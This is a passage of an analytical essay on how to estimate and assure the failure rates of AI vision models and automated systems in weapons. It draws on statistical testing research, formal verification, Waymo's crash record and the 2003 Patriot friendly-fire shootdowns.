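Zhao (2026), who co-wrote the study, returned to the subject in November 2026 with *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. He keeps the basic idea of combining how often each task occurs with how often a model fails across variations of it. But he warns that a small numerical difference between two inputs does not by itself show that they mean the same thing, which weakens the original case for treating a small region as a single class. The variations also have to occur as often in the tests as they do in use. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their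 meaning, altered one language model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. The result shows that variation matters, but estimating how often it causes failures in use would take evidence about which formats people use and how often. Zhao presents his approach as a research plan and says that it has not yet been validated as a whole.

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) instead apply conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from a deliberately pessimistic belief, to models that can make two kinds of error. In their example, a monitor in a driverless car decides when to intervene. The assessor is initially 90 per cent sure that the monitor errs less than about once in nine billion decisions. A long run without errors raises the assessor's confidence to the required 95 per cent, and then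 the monitor makes one mistake.

If the records identify that mistake as a false alarm, the assessor's confidence can fall to zero, and no further run of successes will restore it. This is because the assessor assumed only that the total error rate was above some tiny minimum. A pessimist could then suppose that every sufficiently reliable monitor errs only by missing dangers, in which case a single false alarm would prove that this monitor is not reliable enough.

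If the records show only that an error occurred, not its kind, a finite run of further successes restores the assessor's confidence. Less detailed records can therefore produce a more favourable result, which Salako and Muhammad consider dangerous. The assessor can avoid the collapse in confidence by justifying a minimum rate for each kind of error separately. For a targeting model, this is a strong reason to record wrongly flagged civilian vehicles separately from missed launchers. However, the scenarios are illustrative and are not measurements of a real vision model.

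*TestifAI* (2026) describes a testing method closer to the British study's use of altered images. It scores a model by the share of test inputs that the model still labels correctly after a change such as rotation, then averages the scores across all the tests. These scores are useful for comparing models, but a plain average gives rare changes as much weight as common ones, so it does not estimate how often the model will fail in use.

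None of these three papers gives a useful upper bound on the failure probability of a realistic vision model. They do clarify what such a bound would require, especially evidence about which variations occur in use and records that distinguish between kinds of error.

### What a mathematical proof can cover

In formal verification, a program called a verifier analyses the network's internal numbers and tries to prove, without sampling, that no input within a stated range can produce a forbidden output.

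The best-known example involves prototype networks for ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues checked properties of 45 such networks. Each had 300 artificial neurons and took five numbers as input, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both. They proved, for example, that most of the networks will not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. They also found a case in which one network violated a different property. Engineers can use such proofs to support a safety claim, and such counterexamples to identify a specific fault to fix.

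These networks were small, and larger ones are much harder to verify. Dong and colleagues ran a verifier on one region for each of their four models for digits and photographs, and it could not verify any of the regions. In one of them, their statistical method had estimated that the model misread only about six variations in ten million trillion. Because verifiers often use cautious approximations, a region that cannot be verified does not necessarily contain errors, but the result provides no assurance either. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025) that these verification methods do not yet scale to the networks used in many industrial applications.

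The other obstacle is knowing what to prove, and more computing power would not remove it. In collision avoidance, the inputs are physical quantities, so engineers can write "directly ahead and approaching" as a set of numerical ranges. A hospital or missile launcher in a photograph has no such description. Engineers can instead try to prove that a network's answer stays the same when the pixels of one particular photograph change by less than a set amount.

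A verifier can prove that a network's label is stable even when the label is wrong. If a network labels a photograph of a hospital as a barracks, for example, a verifier might prove that it will give the same label to every slightly altered version of the photograph. Dong and colleagues give the extreme case of a classifier that answers "dog" to everything, which is perfectly stable but useless.

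Even if the original label is right, the proof covers only images very close to that photograph. Pictures of the same building from another angle, or of a different hospital, differ in far too many pixels to fall within that range. Some relevant facts may not be visible. If doctors move their patients into a school, it becomes a hospital but looks the same from the air.

### Inputs chosen to mislead

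An enemy may alter an input so that the model gives the wrong answer, even though the change might not fool a person. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Like the paint pattern that makes a model mistake a bus for a launcher, they can make a rare failure common.

Zhao uses an example from conventional software to show how much the frequency of a failure matters. In a study of nine large IBM products, about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A hundred such faults together cause one failure every fifty years, while a single fault that appears every five years causes ten times as many. A company would sensibly repair the five-year fault first, but an enemy who learns how to trigger a 5,000-year fault can do so repeatedly.

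The same objection applies to the very low error rates within some of the British study's regions. If the model misreads six in ten million trillion variations of a digit, random noise will almost never produce one of them. But even a small picture has so many possible variations that more than 10^1,000 of them would still be misread. A low error rate under random noise is therefore weak evidence that someone looking for a misleading image will fail to find one.

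Zhao therefore treats reliability and security as separate claims and says a reliability figure cannot replace a security argument. For a targeting model, that argument would have to cover what the enemy knows about the model, who can obtain a copy and how quickly its users would notice an attack.

### Putting the estimate into an assurance case

Users of a failure probability estimate that depends on so many assumptions need to see them alongside the number. Dstl had already commissioned a way to present both from Adelard, a London safety consultancy. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) break an assurance case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect each claim to its support. They also ask people writing a case to look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt it. A defeater may show that a claim is false or only remove the reason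 for believing it.

A short chain for the underwater vehicle, with an invented limit, could look like this:

- **Claim:** The network mislabels fewer than one in 1,000 objects when they first come into view.
- **Argument:** The tested regions represent what the vehicle will see, the weights match how often it will see it, and the upper bound on the failure probability is below one in 1,000.
- **Evidence:** The labelled images, the results for each region and the calculation of the bound.
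- **Doubt:** All the images came from a simulation, and real seawater may be murkier.

If nobody can answer this doubt, the evidence no longer supports the claim, however carefully the researchers did the calculation, though the network might still work at sea. The owners could collect images at sea and repeat the estimate, or limit the claim to clear water and add a device that stops the vehicle when visibility falls. That device would need its own evidence, including evidence that murky water doesn't disable it along with the network.

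Bloomfield and colleagues were cautious in 2021 about what such a case could support. One of their examples of a plausible claim is that a system correctly identifies 95 per cent of traffic lights in the city of Vitoria, with 60 per cent confidence. Vision models have since improved, but the form of the claim is still useful because it specifies the place and the degree of confidence. They also listed among their doubts the lack of validated ways to infer a sensor's reliability from test results, and recommended further research on this. The same year, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, described adequate methods of validating these systems as "still under development".

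Paterson and colleagues, at the University of York, set out how developers can gather the evidence while they build the model. Their method, AMLAS, has six stages: defining the model's role, setting its safety requirements, preparing the data, training the model, verifying it and putting it into service. Developers would produce an estimate like the British study's at the verification stage. By then, they should have justified the limit the estimate has to meet and shown that the data suit the intended use.

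The worked example follows a stop-sign detector for a driverless car. The hazard is that the car drives through a junction, so the developers require the detector to find a stop sign within 80 metres in at least 95 per cent of video frames, and to report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1 per cent. They translate these requirements into a minimum precision score of 0.90, which must hold in conditions such as rain, fog and glare. Independent testers then try the model on difficult images that the developers have not used.

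These illustrative limits are far looser than one in a million. At 30 frames a second, a 1 per cent rate would allow 18 false signs a minute. The car's other software is meant to remove most of them by comparing successive frames, but a sign half hidden by a branch may cause an error in every frame. The developers would have to test the complete system to show that such errors rarely get past the comparison.

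AMLAS also requires monitoring after the model enters service, because use can reveal hazards that nobody considered during design. Paterson and colleagues cite an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer that correctly detected cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue, a failure that would count as a success in a score based only on correct diagnoses. The team had to reopen the hazard analysis because it did not include this failure.

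## Driverless cars: what a long public record can show

Monitoring in service has produced far more public evidence about driverless cars than about any learned model in a weapon. Waymo, the taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published crash figures for 271.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, up to June 2026. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or 841 fewer crashes.

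### How the comparison works

US regulators require driverless-car companies to report their crashes. Waymo divides the number of reported crashes that injured anyone, regardless of fault, by the miles driven, and gets 0.67 injury crashes per million miles.

Waymo's researchers derived the human figure, 3.77, from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis operate. They counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They then raised the injury rate, because regulators estimate that police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes. Finally, they gave more weight to the districts where the taxis drive most, since busy districts have more crashes.

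The conclusion holds even without the correction for unreported crashes, which raises the human rate. Removing it lowers that rate to about 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74 per cent. Empty cars could also bias the comparison. The engineer Phil Koopman told Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that about half of Waymo's California mileage has no passenger aboard to be hurt. But crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, including an empty one, also fell by 82 per cent.

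The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US car insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' self-driving cars and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Over 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The researchers did not correct for crashes that people fail to report. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human ones, so some of the advantage may come from slower roads.

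### What the record shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so measuring them takes far more driving. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much more, using the American rates for 2013 as their benchmark.

| What the test has to show, at 95 per cent confidence | Deaths (human rate 1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (human rate 77 per 100 million miles) |
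|---|---|---|
| The car is no worse than people, if it has no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The car's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The car is better than people, if it is truly 20 per cent better (80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row is the 3/n rule applied to miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

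Waymo has now driven almost exactly the shortest distance in the deaths column, but that distance is enough only if there have been no deaths. Zipper reports that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. With two deaths, the minimum rises to about 580 million miles, assuming no further deaths.

Matthew Raifman, a researcher whom Zipper interviewed, divided the miles by the deaths and concluded that Waymo's death rate was higher than the American average of about one per 80 million miles. Two events are too few to support that conclusion, because at 95 per cent confidence they are compatible with anything from about a seventh of the human rate to four and a half times it. The comparison also counts miles inconsistently. When two human-driven cars collide and one person dies, the national rate includes the miles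 of both cars, but if one of the cars is a Waymo, Raifman's method counts the whole death against Waymo's miles alone.

Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths, and reports them together with serious injuries. On that combined measure, its cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. This is good evidence that its cars also have a lower death rate than human drivers, because fatal crashes mostly resemble those that cause serious injuries. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the few serious crashes its cars do have are unusually deadly.

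Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison of deaths between driverless cars and human drivers will take about 2 billion miles. The distance depends heavily on how safe the car is. RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles is for a car only 20 per cent better than human drivers, whereas a car that prevented 80 per cent of deaths would have a good chance of showing some improvement within about 600 million miles.

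All these totals combine many versions of the software. Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Waymo drives enough miles to rebuild its injury record quickly after a reset. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* puts the company's mileage at more than 100 million in the seven months to mid-March 2026, or about 14 million a month. In a month's mileage, human drivers would have about 54 injury crashes and Waymo, at its usual rate, about 10. A month would therefore be long enough to detect an update that raised Waymo's injury crash rate to the human level, but it would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

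### The closed lanes

In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars after several drove past ramp closures into freeway construction sites (Miller 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). The problem continued, and in November California barred the cars from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's motor vehicle department found that three cars had entered construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and that another had tried to get past a Highway Patrol car holding back traffic. The department called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety".

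Days later Waymo issued two more recalls covering all 4,488 of its cars, one for entering closed freeway lanes and the other for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that the company's filing contained no final remedy. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem.

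Nobody could have predicted this from the 82 per cent figure. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo did not yet have enough freeway miles to compare. It also counts only injuries, so if a car drives through a closed lane and happens to hit nobody, those miles are recorded as injury-free.

Even a count of closed-lane entries could look reassuring if someone divided it by total mileage. Suppose a car encounters one confusing closure every million miles and drives into half of those it encounters. It makes this mistake only once every two million miles, but road workers at such a closure face a one-in-two chance that the next such car will drive in.

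Two earlier failures were similar. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars kept passing stopped school buses. On 20 December, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, many Waymos stopped and blocked major intersections. The second failure is more worrying for weapons, because copies of the same software share its flaws, so one unfamiliar situation can stop many of them at once.

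The injury figures can still be correct, because a car can be much safer than human drivers on most days and much worse at a few things that any new driver would manage. Regulators who had only the average injury rate would not have known to take the car off the freeway.

### Better than whom?

Warhead and fuze engineers work to absolute limits, which do not depend on how well people perform. In public debate, people mostly judge driverless cars by a relative standard, under which a car is acceptable if it does less harm than the people who would otherwise be driving.

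At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's cars would meet the older standard of one in a million if it applied to each mile, but not if it applied to each five-mile trip. At three million miles a week, that rate means two injury crashes a week, a frequency nobody would tolerate for warhead accidents.

The difference arises because an accidental detonation doesn't replace a worse accident that a person would have caused. People will keep driving whether or not driverless cars are ready. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents the argument for releasing cars that are only 10 per cent safer than the average driver. The argument is that people keep dying in ordinary crashes while engineers perfect the technology, and that cars in wide use improve faster.

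Critics consider the human average too easy to beat. Streetsblog NYC (2026), a transport news site, calls it a "way too low" bar. Teoh and colleagues argue more carefully that because the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, beating it doesn't by itself make a car "safe". Waymo has used a sober, attentive driver as a benchmark in other research, but it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

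Koopman objects that countries should judge road safety by deaths per head of population, since a pleasant driverless taxi may lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit. That figure understates Waymo's case, because with an injury rate 82 per cent lower, the miles its cars took over from human drivers would have to grow more than fivefold before injuries rose.

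### The case for using the standard in war

People already attack the wrong targets without a learned model, as they did in Belgrade and Kunduz. No army requires soldiers to show an error rate below one in a million before letting them identify a truck.

Suppose soldiers watching drone video misidentify one civilian vehicle in 100 as a launcher, and a model given the same video misidentifies one in 500. If an army refuses to use the model until its error rate falls to one in a million, it will meanwhile misidentify five times as many civilian vehicles as it would with the model, and people in those vehicles may die as a result. Like a driverless car, the model also never gets tired, angry or distracted.

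The relative standard is also practical to test. Showing that the model beats soldiers who err once in 100 takes about 630 vehicles with no more than two errors, instead of three million with none. A model that errs once in 500 would pass that test nearly nine times in ten. This is a serious argument, and anyone who advocates a standard of one error in a million has to explain why civilians should bear the soldiers' extra mistakes until a model meets it.

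Much of the example's force comes from its invented error rate for soldiers of one in 100. If their true rate is one in 1,000, the model is twice as bad as they are. Waymo could calculate a human crash rate because American police record crashes, states estimate mileage and researchers have surveyed how many crashes go unreported. No agreed record like this exists for targeting. The attacker may never meet a witness to a wrongful attack, and the two sides may dispute whether the dead were civilians. No one routinely counts the vehicles that soldiers looked at and correctly left alone, the military equivalent of miles driven. Kalra and Paddock warn that even on the roads, the human rate is uncertain and changes over time. American deaths, for example, fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

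An army could measure the human rate itself by showing recorded video to soldiers and to the model. This would be well worth doing, but it would measure performance in a quiet room, on vehicles that someone had later identified, which leaves out many of the hardest cases.

The relative standard also depends on the number of attacks staying the same. People are unlikely to drive five times as far because a computer is steering, but army leaders want software that lets units decide on many more targets. If a model halves the error rate and the army attacks ten times as often, five times as many attacks go wrong. Counting total harm, as Koopman prefers, is therefore better for weapons.

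An enemy will study a targeting model for ways to make it fail. Other drivers made serious errors in many of the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI examined, but motorists do not study the cars for ways to make them crash. Decoys fool soldiers too, so this is no reason to assume that the model will perform worse than they do. However, a comparison that favours the model may go out of date within weeks, long before anyone has collected a military record comparable to Waymo's 271 million miles.

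Even Waymo had no such record when it began. In 2020, the year its driverless service opened to the public in Phoenix, its cars covered 74,000 driverless miles there. Human drivers would probably have had no injury crash over that distance either. The company uses a safety case to decide whether software is ready for release, then checks that judgement against the crash record. An army would face the same decision before its first attack, with fewer chances to learn from harmless mistakes.

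### Reliable for whom, and where?

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (2024), an article in the journal Ethics and Armed Forces, raises a different objection to comparing machines with humans. It argues that reliability is a property of a weapon as used by particular people for a particular task in a particular place. A rifle that seldom jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps the sand out. On this view, it makes no sense to compare a machine's reliability with a person's, and the proper comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones.

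Waymo's figures support comparing its cars with human drivers in the same place. The reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65 per cent in Los Angeles to 90 per cent in San Francisco, mainly because the human rates differ so much. The company advises against comparing its cars with a national average. The proposed comparison is also more realistic for weapons, since a model that performs well alone may do badly with a hurried operator who accepts whatever it suggests.

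Five kinds of unit in four kinds of terrain make 20 combinations. If nobody can assume that results from one combination apply to the others, supporting a failure-rate limit of one in 1,000 for each takes 60,000 failure-free trials in total instead of 3,000.

The article is less convincing about a missile that homes in on the strongest radio signal and cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If it hits the civilian one, the article treats the missile as reliable and its users as negligent, because the missile did what anyone who understood it would have predicted. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but counting failures this way would let a weapon keep a perfect record while destroying civilian transmitters. Under the comparison the article recommends, such an attack has to count against the missile and its user together.

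### What the Geneva paper claims

The most direct attempt to apply the driverless record to weapons comes from Mary Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot. She turned to cars because armed forces do not publish their AI failures. Writing for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, sorts the self-driving crashes in California in 2023 into four groups:

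- **Possible false detections, 50 per cent.** The car brakes for something that isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it.
- **Unexpected actions by others, 33 per cent.**
- **Missed detections, 10 per cent.** Waymo's cars have hit poles and gates, for example.
- **Planning mistakes, 7 per cent.** The car perceives the scene correctly and then does the wrong thing.

She expects weapons to fail in the same ways. She writes that developers had foreseen only the two smaller groups, and that the two larger ones emerged on public roads.

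Her main evidence for false detections is that people get hit from behind in only about 30 per cent of their crashes. But one kind of crash can make up a larger share of the total even when it happens less often. In Waymo's figures through June 2026, front-to-rear collisions make up about 48 per cent of its injury crashes, compared with about 17 per cent for human drivers. Yet Waymo had 88 of these collisions, where human drivers would have had 169. Their share rose because other kinds of crash fell even more. Teoh and colleagues measured the narrower risk of being hit from behind and found it 40 per cent lower for Waymo than for people, although the uncertainty range just includes no difference.

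A rear-end collision also doesn't show that the driverless car braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, because a car waiting at a red light can be hit from behind too. Cummings is right that false detections happen and right to worry about them, since a weapon that detects a nonexistent launcher may fire at it. But the crash data don't show how common false detections are.

Cummings's example of an unexpected action is a crash in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that General Motors has since closed. The Cruise car hit her, failed to detect that she was underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the kerb. Cummings concludes that such systems cannot drive defensively or anticipate what they do not see. As a general claim about driverless cars, this fits poorly with Waymo's record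 of 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 96 per cent fewer between vehicles at intersections. Much of her 2023 data probably comes from Cruise, since Teoh and colleagues attribute 38 of that year's driverless crashes worth reporting to the police to Cruise and 16 to Waymo. The closed lanes and the power cut do support a narrower claim, that cars with an excellent average record can still fail badly in unfamiliar situations.

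Cummings goes further and argues that any claim that AI drives better than people is false, because remote staff help every company's cars. Waymo's staff supply information when a car is unsure, and an outside auditor found that the programme followed industry practice, but how often they step in is not public. The record therefore reflects the performance of the software and the staff together. Remote staff still seem unlikely to explain the drop in pedestrian injuries, because avoiding those injuries depends on braking within a second or so. Reliance on remote staff matters more for weapons, because if a model needs occasional remote help, a record collected with good communications is weak evidence of how it will perform when the enemy jams them.

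The paper's evidence on generative AI, which produces text and images, is out of date. Its figure of 53 per cent accuracy on spatial reasoning comes from a study that first appeared in 2022, and its doubts about the models' mathematical ability date from 2024. Current models are far better at both. That doesn't make them fit to control weapons, but the case against them should rest on tests of current models.

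Cummings rejects a ban on AI in weapons as impractical because the same technology runs household devices and aircraft. This is a weak reason, since governments can forbid a use without forbidding the technology. She seems to accept this elsewhere, as her notes cite her own 2025 paper, *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*.

She recommends physical testing, on ranges that several countries could share, instead of reliance on simulation. The driverless record supports this more strongly than any of her other points. Waymo tests its software in simulation as well as on roads, and its cars still drove into closed lanes and past school buses. A range would catch some failures of that kind before anyone was in danger. But its staff could stage only the situations they thought of, whereas Waymo's cars encountered these situations by driving millions of miles among road crews,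 police officers and children who were not part of any test.

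## Patriot missiles in 2003: friendly aircraft shot down

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Armed forces seldom explain in public how their weapons came to attack the wrong target, but in these cases investigators released enough for outsiders to follow most of what went wrong.

Patriot's computer classified each object on the radar using written rules about how the object flew and whether it answered a radio query. It did not use a learned model, so the accidents are no evidence of how often a neural network would mistake an aircraft for a missile. But the rules were only one of several causes, and most of the others would have remained with a better classifier. Officers who review targets proposed by AI are also in much the same position as Patriot's crews were.

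### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, two Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait. As the second began its descent, a Patriot system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's identification equipment queried the aircraft and got no reply. The battery's crew fired, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

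The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the RAF's board of inquiry found several factors behind the accident. One was that Patriot's rules for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were so broad that an aircraft descending normally towards an airfield fitted them. The rules' writers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not on the ones Iraq was known to have.

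The Tornado's identification equipment should have prevented the mistake, but it had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit did not always display. The equipment had passed a check before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

The crew had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

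How long they could have waited is unclear. The board says they had about a minute, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led its study of the shootdowns. A minute is still the better estimate, because the board had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder, and Hawley mentions his figure only in passing.

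The classification, the identification equipment and the human failed together, and these three safeguards were less independent than Scharre describes. The missing identification reply was one of the grounds for classifying the Tornado as a missile, and the board found that a reply would have prevented the classification. The crew then relied on both the classification and the missing reply, so a single faulty power supply weakened all three safeguards.

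*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and judged that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. A count of failures that included only violations would have omitted this shootdown.

### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reported that after the Tornado's loss, a British commander told his crews that the Americans had changed their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". Within days, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him, destroying the radar but killing nobody. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew back to his aircraft carrier.

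Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* how the change of rules contributed. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless somebody stops it. Units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that they could leave the computer in automatic mode and still take a second look before anything fired.

Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to radar interference. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so readying a launcher was the same as ordering it to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it. Hawley believes the missile's seeker searched for the nonexistent target and found White's aircraft. White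 radioed that he had seen two missiles launch, and he died six seconds later.

The official summary is less informative. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that Central Command took more than 20 months to release it. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the summary blames two batteries for misidentifying the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers for violating launch procedures, without explaining either error. If Hawley is right, better software for telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved White, because the computer was not tracking an aircraft when it raised the alarm.

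An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, did not hold the crews responsible either.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot shot down few friendly aircraft relative to the number of coalition flights in the war, but they made up a large share of the targets it attacked. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted about 41,000 coalition sorties, each a single flight by one aircraft. Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. US batteries attacked 11 targets, nine missiles and these two aircraft, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly.

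The measures differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. When targets are rare, even a tiny error rate among everything else produces many false alarms for each real one (the base-rate problem). The table applies different error rates to the Board's figures, assuming the system recognises all nine missiles.

| Friendly sorties that the system mistakes for a missile | Expected false alarms | Share of all alarms that are false |
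|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% |
| 1 in a million | 0.04 | 0.5% |

A system that correctly identified 99.9 per cent of friendly sorties would have raised more than four false alarms for every real one. To keep false alarms below 1 per cent of all alarms, it could misidentify no more than one friendly sortie in about 450,000.

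Even the table understates the risk, because many batteries can misidentify the same flight. The coalition deployed about 60 batteries. If each had observed every sortie once, they would have made 2.46 million observations, and an error rate of one in a million per observation would have produced two or three false alarms. The true number of observations is not public. It may differ from this estimate because no battery could see the whole country, but one battery might see the same aircraft repeatedly. The Defense Science Board says only that possible observations ran into the millions. A classifier that met the fuze standard on each observation might still have put two friendly aircraft in danger. Testing whether it met that standard would have required three million observations without an error, roughly as many as were made during the war.

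Base rates also differ between kinds of target. Of the ten known US attacks on supposed ballistic missiles, nine were correct. The only known attack on a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado. Aircraft usually launch such missiles, and Central Command reported that no Iraqi aircraft took off during the war. If none were launched from the ground either, every anti-radiation missile alarm was false, however accurate the classifier. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, asked UPI why Patriots were targeting any aircraft at all. Commanders could not have been certain on the third night that Iraq's air force would stay on the ground, but they had reason to be far more suspicious of anti-radiation missile alarms than of ballistic missile alarms.

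### What the crews could add

A person who checks a machine's alarms needs some way to tell true alarms from false ones. About four in five of Patriot's attacks in the war were on real missiles, so a crew that overruled alarms at random would have let through more missiles than it saved aircraft. Without better information, it was sensible to trust the computer. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed contact with other units, practice at spotting false alarms and time to watch the track, but had little of any of these.

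Hawley blames decisions made years earlier. Developers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Operators went from controlling the weapon to supervising a computer that controlled it. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. But training still consisted largely of what an Army inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

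Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if a person has to press a button. The Tornado shootdown supports this conclusion, because a person approved the shot. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, draws a similar lesson from other recent operations and warns against relying on human control of the trigger alone. Scharre points out that the people were still useful, because they stopped each failure from turning into a series of failures.

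### What the tests had shown

Patriot batteries had made such mistakes in exercises for years. In 1988, when radios and identification equipment were jammed, batteries "fired" on half the friendly aircraft that strayed into their zones. With the identification equipment working, the rate was 6 per cent. These rates apply only to aircraft that had already strayed, so they don't predict how many of 41,000 flights a battery would attack, but they showed that the danger was real. A 1993 test in crowded airspace also produced what the National Research Council called unacceptably high levels of simulated friendly fire.

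In another simulation, friendly aircraft that left their routes returned within 79 seconds, while hostile ones stayed off them for at least 90. When crews waited 60 seconds before firing, the risk to friendly aircraft fell by 86 per cent and no additional hostile aircraft got through. Waiting would not work against ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly. It would also have used up the whole minute the Tornado's crew had, although the British board's finding suggests that a shorter wait might have been enough.

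Testers had found that both the Patriot's classification and its identification equipment were unreliable. Coyle said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that fixing the identification problems "clearly was not a priority". The Defense Science Board was puzzled that such a familiar fault had never received enough support to be fixed properly. The system depended on crews catching the computer's mistakes, but nobody had tested whether they would. When human errors appeared in tests, officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training problems to be dealt with later, and according to Hawley most were never addressed.

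### What changed afterwards

The head of RAF Strike Command reviewed the British board's findings and added recommendations, including checking each aircraft's identification equipment with a controller after take-off and making the Tornado's cockpit warning respond to every kind of failure. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes a setting called Weapon Safe that the US Army added. It requires operators to consent explicitly to each attack, without the confusion over standby that contributed to White's death. Trainers began using incidents like those of 2003 and taught crews how to question a classification.

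Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems. Hawley, who worked on the remedies and helped evaluate them, was less satisfied. In a 2006 test of software meant to fix the faults, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. Hawley wrote in 2017 that they still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training was not much longer. His account deserves more weight because it rests on failures in tests rather than a general impression of progress.

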